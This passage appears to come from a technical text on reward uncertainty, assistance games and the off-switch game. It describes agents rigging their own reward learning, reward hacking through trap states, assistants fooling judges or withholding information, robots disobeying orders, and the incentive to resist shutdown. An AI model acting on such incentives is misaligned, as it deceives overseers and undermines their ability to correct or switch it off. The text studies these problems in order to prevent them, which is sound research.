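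In one task, an agent saw images of handwritten digits and chose among eleven actions. Ten were guesses at the digit, which earned a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. The eleventh, which the researchers thought of as asking for help, always gave 0.25. Nobody told the agent that this action was safe. After training, the researchers showed it pictures of clothing. An agent that took whichever action a single network rated highest asked for help less than 2% of the time. The most cautious agent, with k = 1 and N = 20, asked 89% of the time when it planned for each picture separately, and 68% of the time for handwritten letters. Many of the letters it didn't ask about, such as "o" and "s", looked like digits.

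The rate for clothing fell to 29% when the agent had to choose one policy for the whole collection of pictures. In that case, the k worst reward functions are the ones that are worst on average over all the pictures, and they may not be especially bad for any given picture.

This caution had little effect on familiar images. All the agents identified at least 96.9% of the digits correctly, and even the most cautious asked for help with fewer than 2% of them. But the caution depended on adequate training. In a version with noisy rewards, agents trained on 1% of the digits didn't ask for help more often as the criterion became stricter. Their networks hadn't yet learned that asking for help, the eleventh action, reliably gave a small reward, so it looked risky too.

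The researchers also built a small driving game in which obstacles appeared only beside the road during training. When obstacles later appeared on the road itself, the cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer of them, while the other agents almost always drove at full speed. The algorithm evaluates every policy exactly and assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities, so it does not yet scale to complicated environments.

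### Discounting uncertain rewards

A cheaper rule leaves out the worst case and shrinks the value of uncertain actions. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action by

J(s, a) = μ / ( 1 + λ(α · σ_m + β · σ_h) )

where μ is the average value estimate of an ensemble of five, σ_m is the disagreement within the ensemble, and σ_h is the disagreement among people who rate the reward. The numbers λ, α and β (here just a weight) control how strongly each kind of disagreement counts.

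The tests used grids with a goal that gave a reward of 10 and "traps" that gave 4 but were bad according to the true reward. On the largest grid, discounting reduced trap visits from about 4,290 to 274 over the last hundred episodes. Another comparison illustrates the average-reward result. An agent that measured both kinds of disagreement but didn't use them in its scores visited traps 13.5 times per episode, not much less than an ordinary agent's 16.2. Discounting reduced the visits to about zero.

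However, the raters were simulated, and one of them scored only the traps erratically. Disagreement between the raters therefore showed the agents where the traps were, which disagreement between real raters might not do. The agents also earned much less reward. On the largest grid, the average per episode fell from 166 to 1.2. Most of the 166 came from traps, but walking directly to the goal would have earned about 8. In the main comparison, the discounting agent's true return was −4.0, which is what it would have earned by wandering for 40 steps at −0.1 each without reaching anything. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between this agent's observed and true returns, but the returns given, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. Training took two to three times as much computation as with a single value estimate.

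The formula also makes an action with a negative average reward look better as uncertainty rises, because increasing the divisor brings a negative score closer to zero. In the original example, y averages −2 with a standard deviation of 9.8. With Singha's settings of λ = 2 and α = 0.5, and no disagreement among raters, its score is −2 / 10.8, or about −0.19. The agent would therefore prefer y to an action whose reward is known to be −1. Singha's proof that the score falls as uncertainty rises covers only positive values.

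### Pessimism and precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an idealised agent that is unsure about its whole environment, including the rewards. The agent ranks its world models by probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among those models. In the example with A and B, an agent with a threshold of 0.7 considers both hypotheses and picks z. With a threshold of 0.5, it considers only A, so it picks x and expects 10. A low threshold can thus make the agent more confident than one that averages over the hypotheses.

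The agent also has a mentor, such as a human expert, who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and its probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward ½, the agent learns to favour the first.

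Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E within a certain class of complexity, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world model, and c · w is the prior probability of a doomsday model, which is identical except that all rewards after E are zero. Until E happens, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can count against the doomsday model. If β is high enough, the doomsday model stays in the set, and any plan that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or defers to the mentor. The designers don't need to describe E or even think of it.

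If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, the agent needs a threshold of β = 0.99999 to avoid E with a probability of at least 99%. The result also applies to good events, since the agent cannot tell an unprecedented cure from an unprecedented disaster. The mentor therefore has to be the first to cause any such event. The theorem gives no protection if the mentor causes a catastrophe.

Nobody can compute this agent's decisions unless its set of models is very simple, and the performance guarantees hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor. Cohen and Hutter also cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which a more extreme form of pessimism did more harm than good.

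### When the agent can influence what it learns

So far, asking has revealed a fact that the agent could not change. Suppose instead that the agent can ask a leading question that always gets the answer "B", and that its update rule treats every answer as true. With the rewards under B doubled, the agent calculates an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 − 2 = 12 from an honest question and 20 − 2 = 18 from the leading question, so it prefers the leading question. But by the original probabilities, y is worth only 2 on average, so subtracting 2 for asking leaves an expected reward of 0.

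Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would prevent this. A learning process is unriggable if the reward function that the agent expects to end up with, averaged over the possible outcomes, is the same whatever policy it follows. This has to hold from every point in its history onwards. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment determines which reward is correct, or how probable each one is, and the agent only infers which environment it is in:

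P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse need not hold.

In the running example, a child who will become either a banker or a doctor takes the first parent's answer as final. The banker reward is 10 and the doctor reward is 1.

| What the child believes about the answers | Property |
|---|---|
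| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent independently says "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | riggable |

In the third case, the child chooses a reward by choosing whom to ask. The child will ask the mother even if doing so lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 available for becoming a doctor. Yet asking the mother is then worse than asking the father under both the banker reward and the doctor reward. Armstrong and colleagues proved that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes such a choice, while for every riggable process, the best policy would make one after some relabelling of the reward functions.

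An unriggable process can still give an agent a bad incentive. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to have the two rewards swapped, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap the rewards, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

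Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a grid version of the career example, taking the mother's answer as the correct one. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them, stayed officially undecided and went for the money. It expected 4.9 but got −0.1 under the correct reward, when it could have got 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but got 2.45, while an agent that relied on the mother's answer got 5.0.

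The agent must also score rewards using its beliefs from the right time. R* scores a whole history by the agent's beliefs at the end. *Reward function learning: the value function* compares this with other rules, using the example of a robot that can cook or wash and has levers that set which of the two its reward favours. If the robot scores each step by its beliefs at that step, it sets the reward to favour cooking, cooks, resets it to favour washing, and washes, collecting both rewards. If it counts only future rewards, it plans to cook first and then set the reward to favour cooking. But once it has cooked, it no longer counts the reward for cooking, so it abandons the plan.

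Scoring by final beliefs makes the robot consistent, but it does not stop the robot from manipulating what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from R* alone whether the learning process behind it is riggable. A determinate objective can therefore give the robot an incentive to tamper with the evidence.

To prevent an agent from influencing what it learns about its reward, Armstrong and colleagues propose that it learn what it would have learned under some fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise "the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour" can write its own reward and put it in the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so if told to maximise the reward that would have been there if nobody had switched the agent on. This method makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but the designers have to choose the default policy and define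 terms such as "asking" and "parent" in advance. They add that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

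## Assistance games: helping someone whose goal is unknown

In the methods so far, a person demonstrates a task, answers questions or writes a reward function, and the agent does the rest. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant work on a task together. They share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The person can therefore choose actions partly to inform the assistant, and the assistant can take this into account when it interprets them.

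Alan Fern and others studied such problems in 2014 under the name "hidden-goal MDPs". In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others called them cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and many researchers now call them assistance games.

### The formal game

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the game as a Markov decision process with a second player and a hidden goal:

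- The human and the assistant each have a set of actions. The next state s′ has probability P(s′ | s, a_H, a_A), where a_H is the human's action and a_A is the assistant's.
- At the start, nature draws a goal θ from a known prior distribution. The human sees θ but the assistant does not.
- At every step, both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_A; θ).

The goal θ can be anything that determines the reward, such as a set of tests that a piece of code should pass. The human's policy π_H chooses an action from the state and θ. The assistant's policy π_A has only the history of states and actions to go on. The same number measures both players' success:

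J(π_H, π_A) = E[ Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, a_H, a_A; θ) ]

The players never have conflicting interests, so the difficulty comes from the assistant's lack of information.

Suppose the human follows a fixed policy. To the assistant, the human is then just part of the environment, and the game becomes a POMDP in which θ is the hidden part of the state. The probability of each next state is an average over what the human might do:

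P(s′ | s, θ, a_A) = Σ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · P(s′ | s, a_H, a_A)

Each human action is also evidence about θ. The assistant uses Bayes' rule to update b(θ), its probability for each goal, as the delivery robot did when it watched the nurse. The behavioural model is the human's policy π_H. An assistant policy that maximises J for a given human policy is a best response to that policy.

The problem is circular when the human can adapt. The human's best action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on the human's policy, including what the human would have done with a different goal. Solving the game then means finding a pair of policies that work well together. The off-switch game is a small assistance game in which the human can also switch the assistant off.

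### Helping before the goal is clear

In 2020, Rohin Shah and others compared assistance with the two-stage approach of learning a reward function and then optimising it. They argued that an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better because it can help while it is still learning what they want.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a cooking example that shows how an assistance game differs from a two-stage system. A person asks for a quick Italian dinner and puts water on to boil. The robot infers that pasta is more likely than rice and fetches some pasta. The person adds it to the pot, which makes pasta more probable but leaves the dish uncertain, so the robot asks whether the sauce should be red or white. A two-stage system would have to settle the sauce before fetching the pasta, or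 guess. Once it started acting, it would also ignore anything the person did to correct it.

According to Laidlaw and colleagues, another advantage of assistance games over RLHF is that the assistant gains nothing by fooling the human. RLHF rewards an assistant for pleasing the people who judge it, even if it misleads them, whereas the reward in an assistance game depends on the human's true goal. But to train an assistant this way, designers need to calculate the true reward. They can do this in a simulation, where they set the goal themselves, but not for a real user whose goal they don't know.

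### The inference ceiling

A pedagogic human chooses actions partly to teach the assistant, and a pragmatic assistant assumes this when interpreting those actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows why this matters in a game where a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from four blocks.

After two turns there is a stack of two blocks, and each player has one block left. One shape, "wide", needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other, "tall", needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

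| Person's block | Robot's block | Reward if the goal is wide | Reward if the goal is tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| side | side | 2 | 0 |
| side | top | 0 | 2 |
| top | side | 0 | 2 |
| top | top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the robot is a passive observer that interprets the person as IRL usually does, as an expert working alone. An expert who wants the wide shape always puts the next block at the side. An expert who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so chooses the side half the time. If b is the robot's prior probability for wide, then after the person places a block at the side it becomes

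b / ( b + ½ · (1 − b) ) = 2b / (1 + b)

The robot cannot become more confident than this by assuming the person is more rational, because the formula already describes a person who makes no mistakes.

After the person puts a block at the side, the robot does the same only if its probability for wide is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3. Suppose b is 0.2 and the person wants the wide shape. If the person puts a block at the side, the robot's probability for wide rises only to 1/3, so it puts its block on top. If the person puts a block on top, the robot concludes that the goal is tall and puts its block at the side. They build the tall shape whichever move the person makes.

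Such a ceiling appears whenever, for someone working alone, every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. If the two goals have exactly the same best actions, the robot learns nothing.

### How pragmatic interpretation removes the ceiling

A person who wants the tall shape and knows that the robot is watching has a reason to put the block on top, because this leaves the robot in no doubt. A block at the side is therefore a sign that the person wants the wide shape. Lazarski and Fisac turn this idea into a calculation with four steps:

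1. Work out what an expert would do alone under each goal.
2. Imagine a passive robot that interprets people in this way and usually, but not always, chooses the best response.
3. Work out what a person who anticipates this robot's responses would do under each goal.
4. Interpret the real person's action as if it came from the person in step 3.

With b = 0.2 and a Boltzmann-rational imagined robot with β = 1, the person in step 3 can expect these rewards:

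| Person's block | Expected reward if the goal is wide | Expected reward if the goal is tall |
|---|---|---|
| side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

The side is now better only for the wide shape, and the top only for the tall one. A pragmatic robot that expects the person to choose the better action therefore becomes certain of the goal after one block. It responds correctly with any prior that gives both goals some probability.

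The result depends on the imagined robot sometimes making mistakes. If it never made any, it would build the tall shape whatever the person did, so the person in step 3 would have no reason to prefer either action. If it makes very few, with β = 10, the person's two options differ by only about 0.0025 under either goal. The real person's choice would then be a clear signal only if they were extremely sensitive to small differences.

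Lazarski and Fisac proved that this one round of reasoning finds an optimal pair of strategies for a class of games they call action-separable. In these games, each goal has at least one signal, an action that is best for a teaching human under that goal and no other. After the signal, the two players must also still be able to earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The block game qualifies because the players can still earn 2 after either signal. The computation takes about as long as planning with a known goal.

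A game with more goals than human actions cannot be in this class, because there are too few actions to signal each goal separately. Lazarski and Fisac leave to future work games in which one action is best for several goals and so only partly narrows down the goal.

### People who are not teaching

A pragmatic robot can misunderstand someone who isn't trying to teach it. Suppose a person who wants the tall shape acts as if alone and happens to start at the side. The robot takes this as a signal that the person wants the wide shape and also puts its block at the side, so the total reward is 0. If there is a 20% chance that the person wants the wide shape, the average rewards are as follows.

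| Robot | Person acts as if alone | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic | 1.2 | 2 |

Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge earlier criticism that pragmatic robots depend more on correct assumptions about people. They reply that such a robot at least gives people more control. Someone who learns its convention can get either shape, whereas nobody can get the wide shape from a passive robot with this prior. This is a strong argument for a robot that someone uses every day, but the extra control doesn't help a new user who hasn't learned the convention.

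The mismatch can have much worse effects in other games. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who repeatedly chooses among several options through a robot, without knowing at first which option gives the highest reward. The person can use each choice purely as a code to tell the robot what they have learned so far. The two can learn as well as possible if both know the code, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the choices differently.

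### AssistanceZero

Most assistance games solved before *AssistanceZero* had fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In a simplified version of Minecraft, a human and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and only the human can see the plan. Either player can move, place a block or break one. Each correct placement or removal earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point. The assistant needs to know little about the plan to help dig a foundation, but a lot to help add the final decorations.

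Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of the human and trained an assistant with PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm. PPO could easily build a house from a known plan, but with a hidden plan the assistant built essentially nothing. They think this was because the rewards were too noisy. The shared reward depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the plan was sometimes wrong and lost a point. From this one signal, PPO had to learn both to predict the plan and to act on its predictions. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the reward was that placing and breaking blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do neither.

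Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and adding a training signal that encouraged correct placements, helped slightly. But the first change means that the assistant and the human no longer share a reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and searching through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the result and reward of each move, but an assistant knows neither what the human will do next nor what the plan is. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network with four outputs, or heads:

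- a policy head, which suggests actions for the assistant;
- a value head, which estimates the total future reward;
- a goal head, which gives probabilities for the type of block that belongs at each location;
- a human-action head, which predicts what the human will do next.

The goal head avoids listing 10^400 houses. Its probabilities for one location are enough to calculate the expected reward for placing a block there.

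At each step of the search, the program picks an assistant action that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, draws a human action from the human-action head, and works out the next state. It then averages the reward over the possible goals:

R̂ = Σ p̂(θ | h′) · R(s, a_H, a_A; θ)

Here h′ is the imagined history including the human's latest action, and p̂ is the goal head's prediction. Because this prediction changes as the imagined human acts, the search can account for what the assistant would learn by waiting. During training, the policy head learns to imitate the results of the search, the value head learns from the rewards that followed, and the other two heads learn from the true plans and the human's actual actions.

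They tested the assistants on 1,000 episodes with houses that had not appeared in training, using a model that imitates human players.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human model | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with both changes | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

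After training, AssistanceZero did equally well when it chose actions from the policy head without search. Its advantage over PPO therefore comes from how it learns rather than from extra computation when it acts.

### Choosing a human model, and tests with real players

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight models of the human. Two were designed to maximise the reward, one in an approximately Boltzmann-rational way. Both predicted real players' actions badly and built far too fast, completing about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted individual actions much better, but small errors accumulated and the models built too slowly. The best compromise was piKL, a method that searches for rewarding actions but favours actions to which the imitation model assigns high probability. The version they chose completed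 26% of a house in three minutes and 91% in twenty, compared with 25% and 95% for real people.

Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models performed worst when paired with other models, while those trained with piKL generally performed best. This is direct evidence that the standard assumption of noisy rationality can make an assistant less useful, at least in this game.

Sixteen people then tried the AssistanceZero assistant trained with piKL. Each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with a human expert, and with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, in random order. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero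 than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two blocks of a wall that was too high, the assistant broke the other extra blocks.

The study is good evidence that people can benefit from an assistant trained entirely with simulated humans, but weaker evidence that assistance games are better than other training methods. The imitation-trained assistant learned from only nine recorded episodes of one expert's play, and the study did not include a comparison with full RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues considered hard to apply to this game. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior was roughly right. A player who wanted to build something other than a house, such as a maze, would have been a harder test.

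### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible result. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove such a guarantee for a simpler game that repeats for T rounds. In each round, the human sees the current preference θ and acts, then the assistant sees the human's action and responds. Both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preference can change from round to round, but not in response to what the players do.

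A pair of policies works like a code. The human's policy assigns an action to each preference, and the assistant's assigns a response to each human action. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret:

α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward the players earned)

With α = 1, this is the full shortfall from the best pair. With a smaller α, the players only have to match a fraction of the best pair's reward.

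The number of pairs grows extremely fast. Ten preferences, five human actions and five responses already give 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid searching them all by using diminishing returns. Suppose a person has a few gestures for requesting drinks, and the assistant learns one response to each. Adding a gesture that gets coffee helps less if another gesture already gets a drink that coffee drinkers like almost as much. Efficient methods for problems with this structure can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

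They proved that the human and the assistant can achieve this fraction while learning separately. The human's algorithm uses past preferences to choose a good pair of policies, follows the human's policy from that pair, and rarely changes it. The assistant adapts to each change using a standard learning algorithm. The regret for α = 1 − 1/e then grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the best pair earns 0.9 per round, the players are guaranteed about 0.57 per round in the long run. If the players agree beforehand how sequences of human actions correspond to assistant policies, the regret grows only as about T^(1/2).

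No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. This limit concerns the hardest games. Some games are much easier, such as the block game, where one round of reasoning achieves the full reward.

Two assumptions limit how far the guarantee applies to real assistants. The first is that the assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas a real assistant often has to infer how satisfied someone is. The second is that the human follows the prescribed algorithm, which people with their own habits may not do.

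### When each player sees only part of the world

In all these games, the assistant can see everything except the goal. Often, though, both players lack information. For example, a person may not know which programs are compatible with their computer, while the assistant doesn't know what the person wants them for. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which each player may see only part of the state. No efficient method can find the best pair of policies for every such game.

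"Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games" proves that an optimal assistant that fully shares the human's goal must sometimes limit what the human can see, even when another action would have the same effects and reveal more. In one example, the assistant knows which programs are incompatible, but the human doesn't, and the assistant can communicate this only by removing those programs from a list. The human sees fewer options but can choose a program that works. If the assistant can send messages freely, or knows nothing that the human doesn't, there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids such actions.

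An assistant can also have a reason to hide information if the human chooses only for immediate reward, because changing how the options look to the human can reveal what the human prefers. This reason disappears if the human plays optimally or the two can communicate freely in both directions. A Boltzmann-rational human may also make better decisions with less information, if the hidden details would make some choices less clear-cut.

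These results suggest that a shared reward may not be enough to make an assistant transparent. They also show that hiding an observation isn't always deceptive. If the person knows that the assistant removes only incompatible programs, they learn more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues proved that if we judge the assistant by what someone who knows its whole policy can learn, then under some optimal pair of policies it never withholds information. But this pair may require the person to understand and follow an unnatural convention.

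### Dependence on the prior and the human model

An assistant's prior has to include the right goal, or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell showed that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about can keep making mistakes no matter how many instructions it receives. Pragmatic reasoning doesn't fix this, because a person can signal only goals that the robot already considers possible.

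*AvE* (2020) proposes that an assistant should increase the person's empowerment, roughly their ability to bring about different outcomes by their own actions, instead of inferring their goal. This needs no list of possible goals, which is useful when there are too many to specify. But it counts the ability to do something nobody wants as a benefit, and an assistant that only keeps options open cannot finish a task that requires eliminating some.

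Errors in the human model are harder to avoid, because the assistant uses this model to update b(θ) every time the person acts. The assistant can correct some errors by learning about the person as well as the goal, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because it needs some assumption to separate the two. Assistance can provide better evidence, because people can correct the assistant as it works, as the Minecraft players did, and can answer questions. But the assistant still needs a model of what a correction or an answer means.

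### Language-model assistants

Language models could supply the priors and human models that are hard to write by hand. Laidlaw and colleagues outline a way to train a language model in an assistance game where chat messages would be the actions and written task descriptions would be the hidden goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask about unclear requests. It would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, but it could still gain by fooling the judge, so this scheme is safer than RLHF only if the judge is harder to mislead than the user.

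Real conversations also have goals that nobody listed in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets the set of goals grow and change as people work out what they want. Its method extracts possible goals from the conversation, expresses them in ordinary language, and ranks them using simulated users. The paper reports that this method aligns better with users' intentions than methods that don't track goals.

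*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses an assistance game to decide when a language model should ask the user a question. The method, REVOIR, needs no additional training. The model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions to estimate each question's value of information, and asks one only if that value outweighs the burden on the user.

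In one test, a simulated household robot prepared meals for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Without examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences. This was roughly as many as a method that always asked, but REVOIR asked one-eleventh as many questions. With examples, it satisfied 56% of the preferences of new users, while a model trained to ask useful questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

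Another test used ambiguous factual questions. REVOIR often answered immediately when users could correct a wrong answer. In a comparison on a small model, it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when corrections were allowed. Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well, and more reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model better at noticing that it has misunderstood someone. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned for longer, it asked for very few clarifications and seemed to spend the extra effort on composing an answer.

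REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and its users in these tests were simulated by language models. However, REVOIR's model of the user was different from the one that simulated the user, and it performed reasonably well when its model was inaccurate. The obvious next step is to test it with real people, because the Minecraft experiments showed how far a plausible human model can be from actual human behaviour.

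Training a language model in an assistance game would leave open what goal the model had acquired, as training did in CoinRun. A trained assistant may not use an explicit probability distribution over goals when it acts. AssistanceZero, for example, has a goal head, but after training its policy head can choose every action without it.

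## When reward uncertainty makes an agent accept being switched off

Most goals give an agent a reason to keep itself running. Even without a survival instinct, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". But an assistant that is unsure what its user wants may have a reason to leave the switch alone, since a person who reaches for it probably knows something the assistant doesn't. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modeled this idea as a small assistance game in *The Off-Switch Game* and worked out when it holds.

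### The off-switch game

The robot has one action in mind, which is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act without giving the human a chance to intervene, which earns U;
- switch itself off, which earns 0;
- defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The human then either allows it, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

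Suppose the human never makes a mistake and allows the action exactly when U is positive. Deferring then earns U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. If the robot decides alone, the best it can do is act when the average of U is positive and switch itself off when it isn't, for max(E[U], 0). The incentive to defer is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

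The robot's incentive to defer is never negative. For any U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as the value of either option. The incentive is zero only if the robot is sure that the action isn't harmful or sure that it isn't beneficial. If both remain possible, deferring is strictly best.

Suppose a trolley blocks the delivery robot's way. Moving the trolley is worth +10 to the nurse with probability q. Otherwise it holds equipment that someone has set up for a patient, and moving it is worth −10.

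| q | Act | Switch off | Defer to a nurse who never errs | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The robot's incentive to wait is the value of information, as when an agent asks which of two reward functions is correct. It exists only because the nurse's decision depends on U. If lightning controlled the switch instead, and was equally likely to hit it whatever the value of U, waiting would earn some fraction of E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. A robot that models the nurse as a random hazard like this therefore has no reason to wait.

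In the game, disabling the switch and acting without asking are the same move. In practice they differ, because a robot that starts moving the trolley without asking may still stop when the nurse presses the switch.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the nurse makes the wrong decision with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring earns 10 when the action is good and the nurse allows it, and −10 when the action is bad and the nurse allows it by mistake:

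10 · q(1 − p) − 10 · (1 − q)p = 10(q − p)

Acting earns 10(2q − 1), so deferring is at least as good as acting when p ≤ 1 − q. It is at least as good as switching off when p ≤ q. Deferring is therefore best exactly when p is at most the smaller of q and 1 − q, with a tie when they are equal. That smaller value is how often the robot's best guess would be wrong, so the robot should defer when the nurse errs no more often than it would. The highest nurse error rate at which the robot should defer is 40% at q = 0.6 and 5% at q = 0.95, and it falls to zero as q approaches 1.

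Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that is completely certain of U should defer only to someone who never errs. They consider this acceptable in some cases. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving.

The limits of 40% and 5% depend on the gain and the loss being equal. If moving the trolley could do 100 units of harm instead of 10, a robot with q = 0.95 would tolerate an error rate of about 34%, because the nurse would prevent ten times as much harm by stopping a harmful action. Even a confident robot can therefore have a good reason to ask, provided that it recognises how bad the unlikely outcome would be.

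*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the general calculation, which works for any distribution over U. It needs five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the human's probability of deciding correctly in each case. The last two can differ. For example, a nurse who approves every request is always right about good actions and always wrong about bad ones, so deferring to the nurse earns the robot exactly what acting does. The robot then has no reason to disable the switch, but the switch never prevents a bad action.

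Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. This person allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)), the Boltzmann-rational rule for two options. (Their own β is the inverse of this one, so in their notation a larger value means more mistakes.) If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive to defer is

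σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction)

The slope is how quickly the probability that the human allows the action rises with U. A correction is a human decision that overrides what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections are not random, and the second is what it would expect to lose if they were.

With μ = 2 and a human who never errs, the incentive is about 3.1 when σ = 10 but less than 0.01 when σ = 1. If the human instead decides by tossing a coin, the slope is zero and the incentive is −1 for any σ. No amount of reward uncertainty therefore makes it worth deferring to someone whose decisions carry no information.

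Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. In a variant of the game, the robot received a noisy reading of a customer's preferences and chose which action to propose. It earned the most when its uncertainty matched the quality of the reading. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but worse at finding a useful action to propose, and the loss grew with the number of available actions.

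### Obedience and inference

The off switch lets a person veto one action. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders and can either follow them or treat them only as evidence of what the person wants. In each round, the person orders an action and the robot decides what to do. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, and only the person knows the weights. For most of the analysis, the robot's choice in one round doesn't affect the next round.

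A robot that averages over its posterior distribution for the reward weights and then picks the best action earns at least as much reward in expectation as one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues proved that this robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human is noisily rational, the robot can do better than an obedient one only by sometimes disobeying. The more often the human errs, the more the robot eventually gains from its autonomy, although it also learns more slowly because the orders are poorer evidence.

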